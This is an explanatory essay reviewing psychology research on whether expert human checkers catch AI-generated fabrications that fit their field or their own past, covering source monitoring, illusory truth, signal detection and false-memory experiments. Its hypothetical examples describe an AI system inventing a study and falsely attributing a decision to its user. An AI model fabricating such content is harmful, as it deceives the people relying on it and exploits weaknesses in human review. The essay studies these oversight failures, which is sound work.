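# AI fabrications that fit the checker's own field and past, and whether human verification catches them

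## The claim, and how people judge whether something is familiar or true

AI systems that write text sometimes produce fabrications, which are false statements presented as fact, such as an invented source, result, quotation or event, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The usual safeguard is a human checker, also called an "overseer" in writing on AI safety, who decides whether the output is true or acceptable. For technical subjects, organisations tend to pick a specialist, on the view that people who know a field are best placed to see what is false in it. Under expert-in-the-loop review, a specialist must approve AI output before anyone uses it or trains another system on it. A contrary hypothesis, which also sounds plausible, holds that specialists are most easily deceived by fabrications that fit what they already know and what they have done.

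Suppose a kidney specialist asks an AI system to summarise the research on blood-pressure targets in older patients. The summary cites eleven studies, one of which, a Danish registry study of some 2,000 patients, does not exist. It seems plausible to her because Danish registries do produce studies like that, the size is ordinary, and the result agrees with what she sees in her own clinic. She even has a faint sense of having heard someone present it, perhaps at a conference in Copenhagen, and she approves the summary. A tax lawyer reading the same summary would not have that sense of recognition. He might look the study up, or he might accept all eleven without checking.

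The claim could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The expert-versus-outsider reading is that experts accept more fabrications in their field than non-experts do. The inside-versus-outside reading is that the same person accepts more fabrications inside their field than outside it, so a kidney specialist accepts more about kidneys than about tax law. The fit reading is that everyone, expert or not, accepts fabrications that fit what they already know more often than ones that seem odd.

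The claim can be true on one reading and false on another, as some invented figures show. Suppose kidney specialists accept 20% of fitting fabrications about kidneys and 2% of odd ones, while tax lawyers accept 40% and 35%. Fit makes a tenfold difference to the specialists and hardly any to the lawyers. Someone who studied only the specialists could correctly report that fitting fabrications are the ones that fool experts. But the specialists catch more fabrications of both kinds than the lawyers do, so they would be the better choice for the job. The hypothesis as people usually word it is closest to the fit reading. Its practical suggestion, that field experts may be the wrong people to do the checking, depends on the expert-versus-outsider reading, which is much harder to establish. The inside-versus-outside reading matters for the narrower decision of whether to give a specialist work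 from their own corner of a discipline or from a neighbouring one.

Popular opinion holds the opposite, that people catch errors in subjects they know and trust what they read about everything else. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002), in a speech in La Jolla, California, called this the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. You read a newspaper story on a subject you know well, physics for Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton, and find it so wrong that it reverses cause and effect. Then you turn to the foreign news and read it as though the rest of the paper were accurate.

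Crichton had no data. He had promised his audience "a series of bald assertions", and he admitted to borrowing Gell-Mann's name to make the effect sound important. More anecdotes would not have helped much, because a reader can only count the errors he notices. If a story about the film business had contained a falsehood that agreed with everything Crichton believed about the business, he would have taken it as accurate. The errors he complained of were also crude, in stories that reversed cause and effect, as if wet streets caused rain. He may well have been right about those errors, and the fit reading could still be true.

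### Where a feeling of knowing comes from

The specialist's half-memory of Copenhagen involves source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory or a feeling of knowing came from. In the standard account, *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), people infer the source from the qualities of the experience, with more or less deliberation depending on the occasion.

On this account, people infer where a memory came from using its features, because memories carry no label giving their origin. These features include sights and sounds, place and time, the people present, emotion, meaning, and traces of what the person was thinking at the time. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so will probably conclude that it came from the radio. On average, memories of imagined events contain less perceptual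 detail than memories of real ones, and more of the mental work of imagining. But the two sets of features overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell point out in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*.

When something prompts a memory, a few of its features come back, and people usually judge quickly from those whether it is real. They take a lot of detail as a sign of a real event, and little detail as a sign of inference or general knowledge. This judgement is effortless and mostly works, but it fails when a false item comes to mind with the features of a real memory, which a person can supply from genuine experience. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The cognitive neuroscience of source memory*, describe "context borrowing", in which features of a real event come to mind while a person processes a related one, and the two mix into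 a rich and compelling false memory. The specialist really did go to Copenhagen and look at slides about registries in a dim hall, and those details can attach to a study that nobody ever presented. The tax lawyer has no comparable memories. Researchers do not yet know whether the borrowing happens when people take in the new material or later, when they try to remember it.

The slower kind of judgement is a reasoning check, in which the person retrieves more information and asks whether the memory can be right. Johnson and Mitchell's example is a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party. You reject it once you recall that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to make this check when a mistake would have serious consequences. They do it badly when they are short of time or distracted, and even a careful check can fail if nothing they retrieve contradicts the memory.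 The check may also rest on plausibility, which is risky because a person can judge a source plausible without remembering it. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the case of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it is the sort of thing a left-wing newspaper prints. The guess is sensible if newspapers print what people expect of them, but it doesn't require any memory of the newspaper.

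Two well-known habits interfere with the slower check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, so the slower check never starts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that would support what one already believes. *Memory in Context* describes students who guessed that a hidden rule was "consecutive ascending even numbers" and tried only sequences that fitted their guess, so they never found out that any three ascending numbers would do.

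The framework gives little reason to expect false memories to feel different from true ones, since accurate and inaccurate judgements of source arise from the same processes, although people do on average rate false memories as less detailed. Confidence is not a dependable guide either. In *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022) had students study words, each alongside a picture of either a face or a scene, and gave them extra practice on some of the words with no picture present. The practice taught them nothing about which picture went with which word, yet it made them more confident about the pairings for the practised words, whether they were right or wrong. Specialists have had years of practice with the content of their field, so they may likewise feel sure of where they met a finding because they are sure of the finding itself. This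 is a guess, since the participants were students remembering word lists.

### Why fitting statements go down easily

A schema is organised knowledge of how things in a field usually go, and people use schemas to fill gaps. In *Reality Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson describes an early experiment on this that she ran with John Bransford, in which people heard about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Many later recognised the sentence "the spy burned the secret document", which they had never heard, although the fire might not have been lit and the spy might have been hiding the document. Johnson and Mitchell cite a similar result from Brewer and Treyens, who in 1981 had people wait briefly in an office and then asked what was in it. People remembered books that were not there and forgot odder objects that were there, such as a skull.

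These experiments are good support for the fit reading, but they provide no direct evidence about experts, because everybody knows about offices and fireplaces. Experts might make more false recognitions because they have more and better schemas for their field, which give them more material for filling gaps. It is equally plausible that they would make fewer, because their schemas are more exact. A kidney specialist who knows what a Danish registry study looks like would rule out many things that a lawyer would accept.

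Besides fitting a schema, a statement can feel right because of its fluency, the ease with which someone reads or understands it. People often take ease as a sign of truth. The usual explanation, given by Hassan and Barber (2021) in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that ease and truth tend to go together in ordinary life, so people learn to use ease as a marker of truth. Statements that match existing knowledge are easier to process, and according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, people accept them more readily because of this. If that is right, a fabrication that follows a field's patterns should read more smoothly to someone who knows those patterns.

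But most of the experimental evidence on fluency comes from repetition. People judge statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, and Hassan and Barber found that the effect kept growing in experiments with up to 27 repetitions. Other ways of making statements easier to read, such as printing them in stronger contrast, have given mixed results. Researchers have thoroughly shown that repeated statements seem truer, but the hypothesis about experts depends on a different effect, that statements seem truer when they resemble what a person already knows.

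In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues published *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, which challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that knowing the answer blocks the effect. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, participants judged 176 statements, half of them true. Half concerned things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half were obscure. Participants had already seen half of the statements in an earlier phase. Fazio's group compared two models of how people make these judgements. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, people consult their knowledge only if they do not first rely on fluency.

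The difference matters a good deal for anyone who depends on experts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person knows the answer to 60% of a set of statements (K = 0.6), is open to relying on fluency 30% of the time (F = 0.3), and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. If knowledge comes first, this person accepts 86% of the true statements and 26% of the false ones. If fluency comes first, they still accept 86% of the true statements, but they accept 44% of the false ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates is K in the knowledge-first model and (1 − F) × K in the fluency-first model, where the person doesn't use some of what they know.

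Fazio's data favoured the fluency-first model. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested both models in three further experiments and cautiously agreed. The fluency-first model fitted the data every time and did better than the original knowledge-first model. But a revised knowledge-first model, which assumes that people know more about the true statements than the false ones, could not be ruled out, and it sometimes did best when the experimental manipulation was weak. Schmidt and Heck also doubt that F measures fluency alone, since recognition or familiarity could produce the same pattern.

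Part of their reason is an unexpected result from the last experiment, which had 240 participants. Some were told beforehand that 75% of the statements were true, and others that only 25% were. Estimated reliance on repetition was 26% in the first group and 8% in the second. This is a problem for the model, because F should not change with people's expectations. It also suggests that people checking an AI system that is nearly always right may rely more on familiarity, because they have learned to expect true statements.

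In the same literature, the repetition effect disappears if people judge a statement's accuracy when they first meet it, as a checker is supposed to do. It is unclear how much this protects a specialist. She may be reading the summary critically today, but she took in much of what makes it feel familiar over twenty years of talks, abstracts and corridor conversations, when she was not checking anything.

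### How knowledge protects

Knowledge can also help people reject false information. Research on false memory distinguishes two ways in which people reject a lure, a false item that resembles the true ones. *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition* (Ball, Robison and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with people who have studied a list of compound words including "nosebleed" and "skydive", and who then see "nosedive" in the test. In disqualifying monitoring, a person recalls a fact that rules the lure out. They remember seeing "skydive", so they conclude that they cannot have seen "nosedive". In diagnostic monitoring, a person rejects the lure because they don't remember it and think they would if they had seen it. Someone who recently had a rough landing in a plane might reason that they would have remembered "nosedive" if it had been on the list.

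Ball and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to 446 students. Warning the students about lures before they studied the lists did not improve their ability to tell lures from studied words. Students who were good at remembering sources in separate tests, such as which voice had spoken a word, were also better at retrieving the facts that ruled lures out. For the kidney specialist, such a fact would be that the Danish registry in question did not start recording blood pressure until after the study supposedly ended. A fact like that disproves the claim, and an outsider is very unlikely to know it.

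Experts should have their largest advantage when they reason from not knowing of something, because they can infer that if a study existed, they would have heard of it. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) tested whether people find such reasoning convincing. Fourteen undergraduates read short scenarios and rated how likely something was on a scale from −5 to +5. In a typical scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten. The average rating across scenarios was 1.26 when the students were told nothing about what the person remembered, and it fell to −0.78 when the person could not recall the thing. Failure to recall was nearly neutral evidence when the scenario described a novice (−0.10), but the rating fell to −1.46 when it described an expert.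 Failure to recall also counted for more when the thing was memorable, such as an elephant at the zoo rather than a lynx.

This experiment measured what people believe about experts' memories, not whether experts are right to conclude that something is absent because they don't remember it. That depends on how well they know the limits of their own knowledge. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a durian, a fruit with a strong smell. A shopper who smells nothing may conclude that the shop has no durians, provided his nose works. If he is in doubt, he can sniff a mandarin to test his sense of smell. The inference from absence is sound when the person would very probably have noticed the thing had it been there, and knows this.

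For citations, the condition holds in some cases and fails badly in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialist starts out 90% sure that any study in the summary exists, and never recognises one that does not. By Bayes' theorem, if she fails to recognise a landmark trial of a kind she would recognise 95% of the time, her confidence that it exists should fall to about 31%. If she fails to recognise a minor registry study of a kind she would recognise 20% of the time, her confidence should fall only to about 88%. An invented minor study in her own field is therefore a much better way to deceive her than an invented landmark trial. The calculation also assumes that the fabrication does not feel familiar. One that fits well enough to bring Copenhagen to mind produces a faint feeling of knowing, so she cannot treat a lack of recognition as evidence against it. It probably won't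 contradict any fact she can recall either, since it fits because it agrees with the known facts.

Experts also have to judge how much they know, and it is not obvious how anyone does this. Gentner and Collins's second experiment ruled out one natural idea, that people go by how many similar facts come to mind. This matters for checking because tested expertise, what a person knows as measured by a test or established by training, can differ from perceived expertise, how much the person believes they know. Someone who overrates their coverage of a literature will reject real studies they have never heard of. A person who is vaguely sure of having seen everything may instead mistake a new item for one they have forgotten.

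### Poor discrimination and a lenient standard

Knowledge can thus push acceptance of fabrications up or down, and a bare count of how many a checker accepts cannot show what is going on. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for both memory and truth judgements, separates two things that such a count runs together. When a checker accepts a true item, that is a hit; accepting a false one is a false alarm. Write H for the proportion of true items accepted and F for the proportion of false items accepted (unrelated to the F for fluency above). Then

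d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is sensitivity, or how well the person tells true items from false ones. A d′ of zero means no better than chance. The second, c, is the criterion: how much evidence or familiarity the person requires before accepting an item. A negative c means a lenient standard and a positive one a strict standard.

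Here are two invented checkers reading the same material.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Outsider | 70% | 16% | 1.52 | +0.24 |

The expert and the outsider are equally good at telling true from false, but the expert accepts things more readily and so accepts two and a half times as many fabrications. Someone who measured only false alarms would take this as proof of the expert-versus-outsider reading. Some memory experiments have found that people who know a field make more false alarms because they accept things more readily. If this expert adopted the outsider's criterion, the results would be almost exactly the outsider's, 70% hits and 16% false alarms.

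The stricter checker is not always the better one to hire. Suppose both check 1,000 statements, 50 of which are fabrications. The expert misses 20 fabrications and wrongly rejects 95 true statements. The outsider misses only 8 but rejects 285 true statements. If a fabrication in a drug guideline could kill somebody, those 285 wrong rejections are acceptable, but for a background briefing they probably are not. The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common fabrications are. As Mazor observes, it also depends on how good people believe they are at detection, so a checker who misjudges their own knowledge will tend to set the criterion wrongly.

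A third invented checker accepts 60% of true items and 40% of false ones. The false-alarm rate is the same as the expert's, but d′ is only 0.51 and c is zero. This person has no leaning toward accepting or rejecting items, but is poor at telling true ones from false ones. Urging them to be stricter would help very little, because lowering false alarms to 16% would also lower hits to about 31%.

The remedy therefore depends on which problem the checker has. A checker whose criterion is too lenient already has the information needed to do better, so it may be enough to tell them how common fabrications are or to penalize wrong approvals more than wrong rejections. A checker with low sensitivity needs evidence they don't have, such as the cited paper, a database search, or a colleague who knows a different part of the field. The kidney specialist could have looked up the Danish study in a minute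 or two, and the result would not have depended on how familiar the study felt.

The two models of fluency complicate this a little because they imply different remedies. Schmidt and Heck suggest that if people consult their knowledge first, teaching them more and rewarding accuracy should help, because people won't rely on fluency when they know the answer. If fluency comes first, extra knowledge may go unused, and warnings might do more good. The second case would be a problem for expert review, which relies mainly on choosing people who already know a lot.

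## Memory experiments: what people who know a field wrongly remember

Most research on expertise and memory finds that knowing a field helps people remember material from it. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than beginners do, and baseball fans remember more of a baseball story. A smaller group of experiments, going back to the early 1980s, found that people who know a field also wrongly remember more things from it that the experimenters never showed them.

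### Football teams and business terms

Castel, McCabe and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Expertise* (2007), gave 40 students at Washington University in St. Louis two lists to memorise. One had eleven animals that share their names with American professional football teams, such as dolphins, broncos and ravens. The other had eleven body parts. Each word appeared for one second. After ten minutes on an unrelated spatial task, the students had four minutes to recall the words. The researchers checked whether students wrongly recalled any of three lures for each list, which were words that fit the list but were not on it. The lures were eagles, panthers and cardinals, also team names, for the animals, and leg, head and nose for the body parts.

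The students then took a 30-question football quiz. The median score was 17.5, so the 20 students who scored 18 or more became the high-knowledge group and the other 20 the low-knowledge group. The high-knowledge students recalled more of the animals they had seen and also more of the three lures. Group membership accounted for 36% of the variation in true recall and 14% of the variation in false recall. The groups did not differ in true or false recall of the body parts, so neither better general memory nor a general habit of guessing can explain the football result.

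This is weaker evidence about experts than the title suggests. The "experts" were students who knew more about football than half their classmates, and splitting a class at its middle score puts students who scored 17 and 18 in opposite groups. There were only three lures, so wrongly recalling one more, such as "eagles", moves a student's score by a third of the scale. The lures were also real teams, so a student who wrote down "eagles" was wrong about the list but did not acquire a false belief about football.

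R. R. Baird reported much the same in 2003, in *Experts sometimes show more false recall than novices*. Business majors recalled more words from a list of investment terms than other students did, but also added more investment terms that were not on it. Chaviano, Martin and Fulton failed to repeat the football result in *Effect of Expertise on Recall and Recognition*, an undated conference-style poster. They tested 69 undergraduates on sentences about football teams or Star Trek characters and found no extra false memories among those who knew more. But the football experts did not recall more true items either, which suggests that half of the experiment was too weak to detect much. The Star Trek half is better evidence against the effect, because the experts recalled more true items and still made no more errors than the novices.

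Everyone makes mistakes of this kind with ordinary words. People who study "bed", "tired" and "wake" often say they also saw "sleep". According to the review *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, they do this even when told to avoid it, and in some conditions as often as they recognise the words they studied. The football result looks like the same error, made with words that only some people know.

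### False memories of correct deductions

The older experiments in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory* (Arkes and Freedman, 1984) show more clearly how knowledge can both help and hurt memory. Arkes and Freedman gave students a 45-question baseball quiz and compared 16 high scorers, who averaged 37 right answers, with 16 low scorers, who averaged 3. All 32 had read four short baseball stories, and they later rated sentences on a scale from 1 (certain the sentence had been in a story) to 7 (certain it had not).

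The experts were better at telling a test sentence from the original when it changed a fact, such as a player moving up to third base instead of second. They were worse when it swapped one term for a near-equivalent. For example, a story had infielders "expecting a sacrifice", and the test sentence had them expecting a "bunt", which is practically the same thing to someone who knows baseball.

Two other sentences are more relevant to AI fabrications. In one story, the fielding team tries for a double play with one out and runners on first and third, and the runner from third scores. A baseball fan can work out that the double play failed, because it would have ended the inning, and that the batter therefore reached first base, though no sentence in the story states this. The experts gave "The batter was safe at first" an average rating of 2.6 and the novices gave it 3.8, so the experts were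 surer that they had read it.

The researchers meant the second sentence to work the same way, but they made a mistake in writing it. A manager brings in a new pitcher to face a left-handed hitter. Managers typically choose a left-handed pitcher for this, but the test sentence called the new pitcher "the right-hander". The experts rated it 4.7 and the novices 3.4, so this time the experts were better at rejecting it. Whether a sentence fitted made a large difference to the experts and very little to the novices, as in the invented figures for kidney specialists and tax lawyers. But this evidence comes from only two sentences and 32 students, and unlike the invented lawyers, these novices did better than the experts on the sentence that fitted.

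A second experiment used stories set in Ohio, with 16 students from Ohio University and 16 from the University of Oregon. The Ohio students did worse on inferences. For example, they were more likely to misremember a museum of steamboats on "the river" as one of steamboats on the Ohio River. They did better on plain changes of fact, and the two groups did not reliably differ on near-equivalent terms.

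Arkes and Freedman also describe earlier work with trainee speech and hearing therapists, who read a list of symptoms typical of Down's syndrome. Those who made the diagnosis later remembered symptoms of the condition that had not been on the list. Arkes and Freedman worried that experts who do this overestimate how much supporting evidence they had and become too confident. That worry seems reasonable for a doctor who reads a case summary in the morning and relies on memory of it in the afternoon. But most of the experts' extra errors here were false memories of correct conclusions, such as that the batter was safe or that the river was the Ohio.

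### Filling the gaps in a comparison

Mehta, Hoegg and Chakravarti (2011), in *Knowing Too Much*, found errors that can't be explained that way. In their first study, 113 students spent two minutes reading about two video game consoles, with eight features listed for each. Four features, such as hard drive size, could be compared directly. The other four had no counterpart in the other console's description. Twenty minutes later, the students wrote down what they remembered.

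Students with more expertise recalled more true features. They also more often falsely remembered a detail that would complete a comparison, such as a video resolution for the console whose description did not mention one. A student one standard deviation higher in expertise was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in the share of recalled items that were errors of this kind. Students rated their own knowledge and experience, and the researchers did not test them.

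The researchers thought that people who consider themselves experts try harder to compare everything because they feel more accountable for their judgements. Two later studies, with 148 and 136 students, varied what the students expected to have to justify. The table shows the share of recalled features that were false and completed a comparison. The figures are estimates for students one standard deviation below and above the average in self-rated expertise. The first three rows come from the larger study.

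| What the researchers told students | Lower expertise | Higher expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A company may interview you about your choices | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Nothing about accountability | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Your answers are confidential | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| You will have to justify how you decided | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| You will have to justify only your final choice | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The gap in the second row was only marginally significant, but the others are consistent with the researchers' explanation. Students with higher expertise also judged the consoles less well when they had to justify their process. The researchers had designed one console to be better, and among these students it led by 2.42 points when they had to justify only their choice, but by only 0.35 when they had to justify the process. This is a concern for organisations that make specialists write out their reasons for approving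 something, although a specialist who still has the document open does not need to reconstruct it from memory.

### The same people inside and outside their field

When a study compares experts with novices, the two groups may also differ in some other way. Pansky, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Positive and negative effects of gender expertise on episodic memory*, avoided this problem by comparing each person's performance across categories they were likely to know more or less about. Forty students at the University of Haifa first listed as many items as they could in various categories. Women named more cosmetics brands, makeup products and kitchen utensils than men did, and men named more beer makers, tools and ball games. Another 80 students then studied lists from these categories and some neutral ones, and took a recognition test the next day. The lures were items that many of the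 first group had listed.

Students wrongly recognised 70% of the lures from categories their own gender knew better and 51% from the others, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also recognised more of the studied items from the better-known categories, 81% against 68%. The researchers inferred knowledge from group averages rather than testing the 80 students, so a woman who brews beer would count as knowing little about it.

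Students were poor at telling studied items from lures in both kinds of category, scoring 0.58 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the difference between those scores was not reliable. Their criterion for calling an item studied was more lenient in the categories they knew better. They were also better at telling studied items from unrelated lures in those categories, so knowledge did help them reject items that obviously didn't belong.

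Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, tested American football and ice hockey fans' memory for team logos from their own sport and the other one. The fans wrongly recognized more new logos from their own sport, as Castel's results would predict, but they also correctly recognized more of the logos they had studied. Their sensitivity was the same for both sports. Johnson and colleagues argue that the difference reflects a criterion shift, not a loss of memory.

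"Criterion shift" can sound as if the fans had become careless, but the calculation can't distinguish a person who asks for less familiarity from one to whom everything feels more familiar. Suppose lures have an average familiarity of b and studied items b + d, with the usual bell-curve spread of one, and that the person says yes to anything above a cutoff k. Then

d′ = d and c = k − b − d/2

so raising b changes c in exactly the same way as lowering k. With d = 1, k = 0.5 and b = 0, the person accepts 69% of studied items and 31% of lures. If everything in the field feels half a unit more familiar, the same person with the same cutoff accepts 84% and 50%. Sensitivity stays at 1, and c falls from 0 to −0.5.

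Extra familiarity is a more likely explanation than freer guessing. Johnson and colleagues say that the fans struggled to tell whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from years of watching sport, which is a failure of source monitoring. Pansky and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence out of 100, and the average rating for lures was 63 in the better-known categories and 50 in the others. Freer guessing alone should not have raised their confidence. Specialists could in principle correct for this by being stricter about their own field than about others, but they would have to know how much extra familiarity the field gives to things they have never seen.

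### News that never happened

In all these experiments except the product comparisons, the lures were mostly real things or correct conclusions. In *Not strange but not true* (2016), Ciara Greene and Anthony O'Connell used invented news, which is closer to AI fabrications. They asked 489 people to rank seven topics, including football, politics, science and pop music, by interest. Each person then read four news items about their top topic and four about their bottom one, and said whether they remembered the events. One item in each set of four was fictional.

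Greene (2016) reports in *The more you know about a topic the more likely you are* that 25% of people remembered a fictional event from their favourite topic, while 10% remembered one from their least favourite. They also remembered more of the real events from their favourite topic. Greene attributes the false memories to a failure of source monitoring: someone who follows polar bears closely may become convinced that they remember a story about one caught in a trawler's net, though they have never heard it. She doubts that accountability explains the result, because nobody had claimed to be an expert or chosen which topics to answer on.

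Interest still roughly doubled false memories after Greene and O'Connell controlled for knowledge. They also found a separate effect of knowledge, but I would put less weight on that finding. *Knowing too much* (Deasy, 2016), an article for University College Dublin, reports that they measured knowledge by counting how many of the true events a person remembered. Someone who says "yes, I remember that" to almost anything will score well on that measure and will also claim to remember the fictional event. The comparison between favourite and least favourite topics is less affected by this problem, but people may well be readier to say yes about things they like.

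### When experts make fewer false alarms

Other experiments have found the opposite. For *Experts' memory*, Herzmann and Curran (2010) recruited 61 men, about half of them car enthusiasts, and measured their expertise by how well they could tell whether two photographs showed the same model. The men then studied pictures of 40 cars at a time and tried to pick them out from 40 new ones. After adjusting for how often each man said he specifically recollected a picture, the rate of wrongly finding a new car familiar was 33% among the 20 most expert and 45% among the 20 least expert. Expertise also improved recognition overall, but did not affect how readily the men said they had seen a picture before. Knowing cars did not improve their memory of birds, which all of them studied as a comparison.

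One explanation is that experts see differences that novices miss. Wing, Burles and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of prior knowledge enhances memory in experts by reducing interference*, tested 66 birdwatchers and 57 people with other outdoor hobbies. The second group tended to feel they had already studied a bird if it resembled many others in the set. This resemblance did not mislead the birdwatchers, even with South American and tropical species they could hardly ever name. When asked to arrange the birds by similarity, the birdwatchers grouped them largely by biological family, while the others grouped them by colour.

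The experiments that found extra errors also used different lures from those that found fewer. A football fan has seen the Eagles' name and logo many times, but a car enthusiast has never seen a particular new photograph of a car. Johnson and colleagues tested whether this familiarity matters by replacing the logos with unfamiliar photographs from games. The fans then remembered pictures from their own sport better than pictures from the other one. This work was a conference poster, and no full paper seems to have followed, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

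If they are right, it matters whether an AI fabrication is more like a logo or a photograph. An invented study is new to everyone, which suggests that it is more like a photograph and that experts have an advantage. But its parts may be as familiar as a logo, and the invented news stories were also new to everyone.

Wing, Gilboa and Ryan (2024), in *Interactive influences of prior knowledge on episodic memory*, also tested birdwatchers. They showed 41 experts and 45 novices photographs of birds, and then asked whether a set of illustrations showed the same species. The experts did much better overall. They could name 62% of the local species, and for those it made no difference how common the bird was. When they could not name a local bird, they were more likely to believe wrongly that they had studied it if it was common. The novices showed no such effect. The experts seem to have made this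 mistake with birds they had seen often but never learned to identify exactly. A specialist probably knows most of the minor studies in her field in the same way.

### From "was it on the list?" to "is it true?"

Nearly all these experiments asked people whether something had been in the material they studied. A checker has to decide whether a claim is true, and someone can do that well even if they are bad at remembering what they studied. Castel and colleagues cite research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses than third-year interns but were worse at recalling the exact information behind them.

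The change of question also removes the outsider's main advantage. In a memory test, people reject items they find unfamiliar, which is always the right answer for a lure. When an AI system invents a Danish study of blood pressure, the tax lawyer finds it unfamiliar, but he would find a real one unfamiliar too. He has no reason to reject it unless he rejects everything. So even where experts made more false alarms than novices on a list, they wouldn't necessarily approve more fabrications. These experiments give very little support to the expert-versus-outsider reading as a claim about checking.

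Knowing a field can make a new item that fits it feel familiar, and this earlier step does carry over to checking. The news study suggests that it can happen even with events that never took place. This matters when a specialist approves a citation because she thinks she has seen the paper. She is then judging whether she has met an item before, as people did in the memory experiments, but her list is everything she has read and heard in her career. In Pansky's experiment the list was only a day old, and people could still barely tell the items they had studied from new ones that fit.

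## Experiments on false memories of one's own past

An AI system can also fabricate details about the checker. Suppose the kidney specialist's AI assistant writes in a draft review that she decided in March to leave out patients over 85. She made no such decision, but she has left out very old patients before, she worked on this review in March, and the assistant gives a reason she might have given herself. Scholars who find invented works under their own names face a similar problem, as do clinicians who review notes of their own consultations.

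Psychologists have spent decades studying how people come to believe or remember things that never happened to them, and have found that it is not very difficult to make this happen. People may therefore be fooled about their own past decisions, even though nobody else, including an expert such as a tax lawyer, is better placed to know what they decided.

### Imagining an event

Garry, Manning and Loftus (1996), in *Imagination inflation*, asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, the participants imagined some of the events and then rated them all again. Among events they had first rated as unlikely (1 to 4 on an eight-point scale), ratings rose for 34% of those they imagined and 25% of those they did not. When people imagine an event and then become more confident that it happened, the effect is called imagination inflation. The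 effect was small, and the most common outcome was no change in rating.

The 25% is probably regression to the mean. People's answers vary slightly from day to day, so researchers who pick out low ratings will pick many that were unusually low that day. The next ratings will be higher on average even if nobody imagines anything. In 2001, two critics argued that this explained the whole effect. They repeated the experiment with younger and older adults and found that low ratings rose and high ratings fell, whether or not people had imagined the events.

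Defenders of the effect replied that regression should raise scores equally for imagined and unimagined events, so the effect should be judged by the gap between them. In the critics' own data, events that started low rose by an average of 1.20 points when people imagined them and 0.76 when they did not. The defenders' logic is right, since a control condition is meant to allow this comparison. But the gap in the critics' data comes from only four events and was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is less strict than a two-tailed test.

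In studies of false childhood memories, researchers also can't be sure what happened. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, avoided this problem by setting up the events themselves. In a first session, people heard simple instructions, such as to break a toothpick, and carried out some of the actions, imagined others and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions one, three or five times. Finally, they said what they had done in the first session. The more often they had imagined an action, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it, even if nobody had mentioned it in the first session.

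Goff and Roediger's results fit the source-monitoring account. Imagining an action supplies some of the sights and movements of doing it, and people may later take these as signs that they did it. A simpler explanation is that imagining an event makes it familiar, and people take the familiarity as evidence that it happened. Older adults could help decide between the two, because age makes it harder to remember sources but has little effect on familiarity. The critics' older participants showed no extra inflation, which would favour the familiarity explanation. But they may just have found one of the events, finding a ten-dollar bill in a parking lot, hard to believe. They had been about ten years old in 1933, when ten dollars was a lot of money and there were few cars.

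### Events that suit a person's life

In *Planting False Childhood Memories*, Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997) tested whether plausibility affects the planting of false memories. They read descriptions of three true and two false childhood events to 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students. One false event involved a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish ritual. Seven Catholic students and no Jewish students remembered only the false Catholic event. Three Jewish students and one Catholic student remembered only the false Jewish event, and two students remembered both.

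Of the 51 students, ten falsely remembered only the event from their own religion, one remembered only the event from the other religion, and two remembered both. This supports the fit reading, and it also resembles the inside-versus-outside comparison, since every student heard both stories. It is weaker evidence for the expert-versus-outsider reading. The students who falsely remembered a ritual were mostly those who knew it, but the outsiders had an unusually easy way to reject the story. A Jewish teenager can infer from his religion that he probably never took part in a Catholic ritual, while a tax lawyer checking a claim about kidneys has no such shortcut.

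In a second experiment, 20 people told a younger sibling or other close relative about one true event and two false ones, getting lost in a shopping mall and having an enema. Three of the relatives falsely remembered getting lost, and none falsely remembered the enema. *Increasing Belief in the Experience of an Invasive Procedure That Never Happened* (Hart and Schooler, 2006) considers two possible reasons for this difference, plausibility and schematicity. Schematicity is how much a person knows about the way such an event usually goes. Most people could describe a child getting lost in a mall even if it never happened to them. For specialists, the two usually go together, since someone who has run twenty reviews finds another decision about age limits plausible and also knows how such decisions are made.

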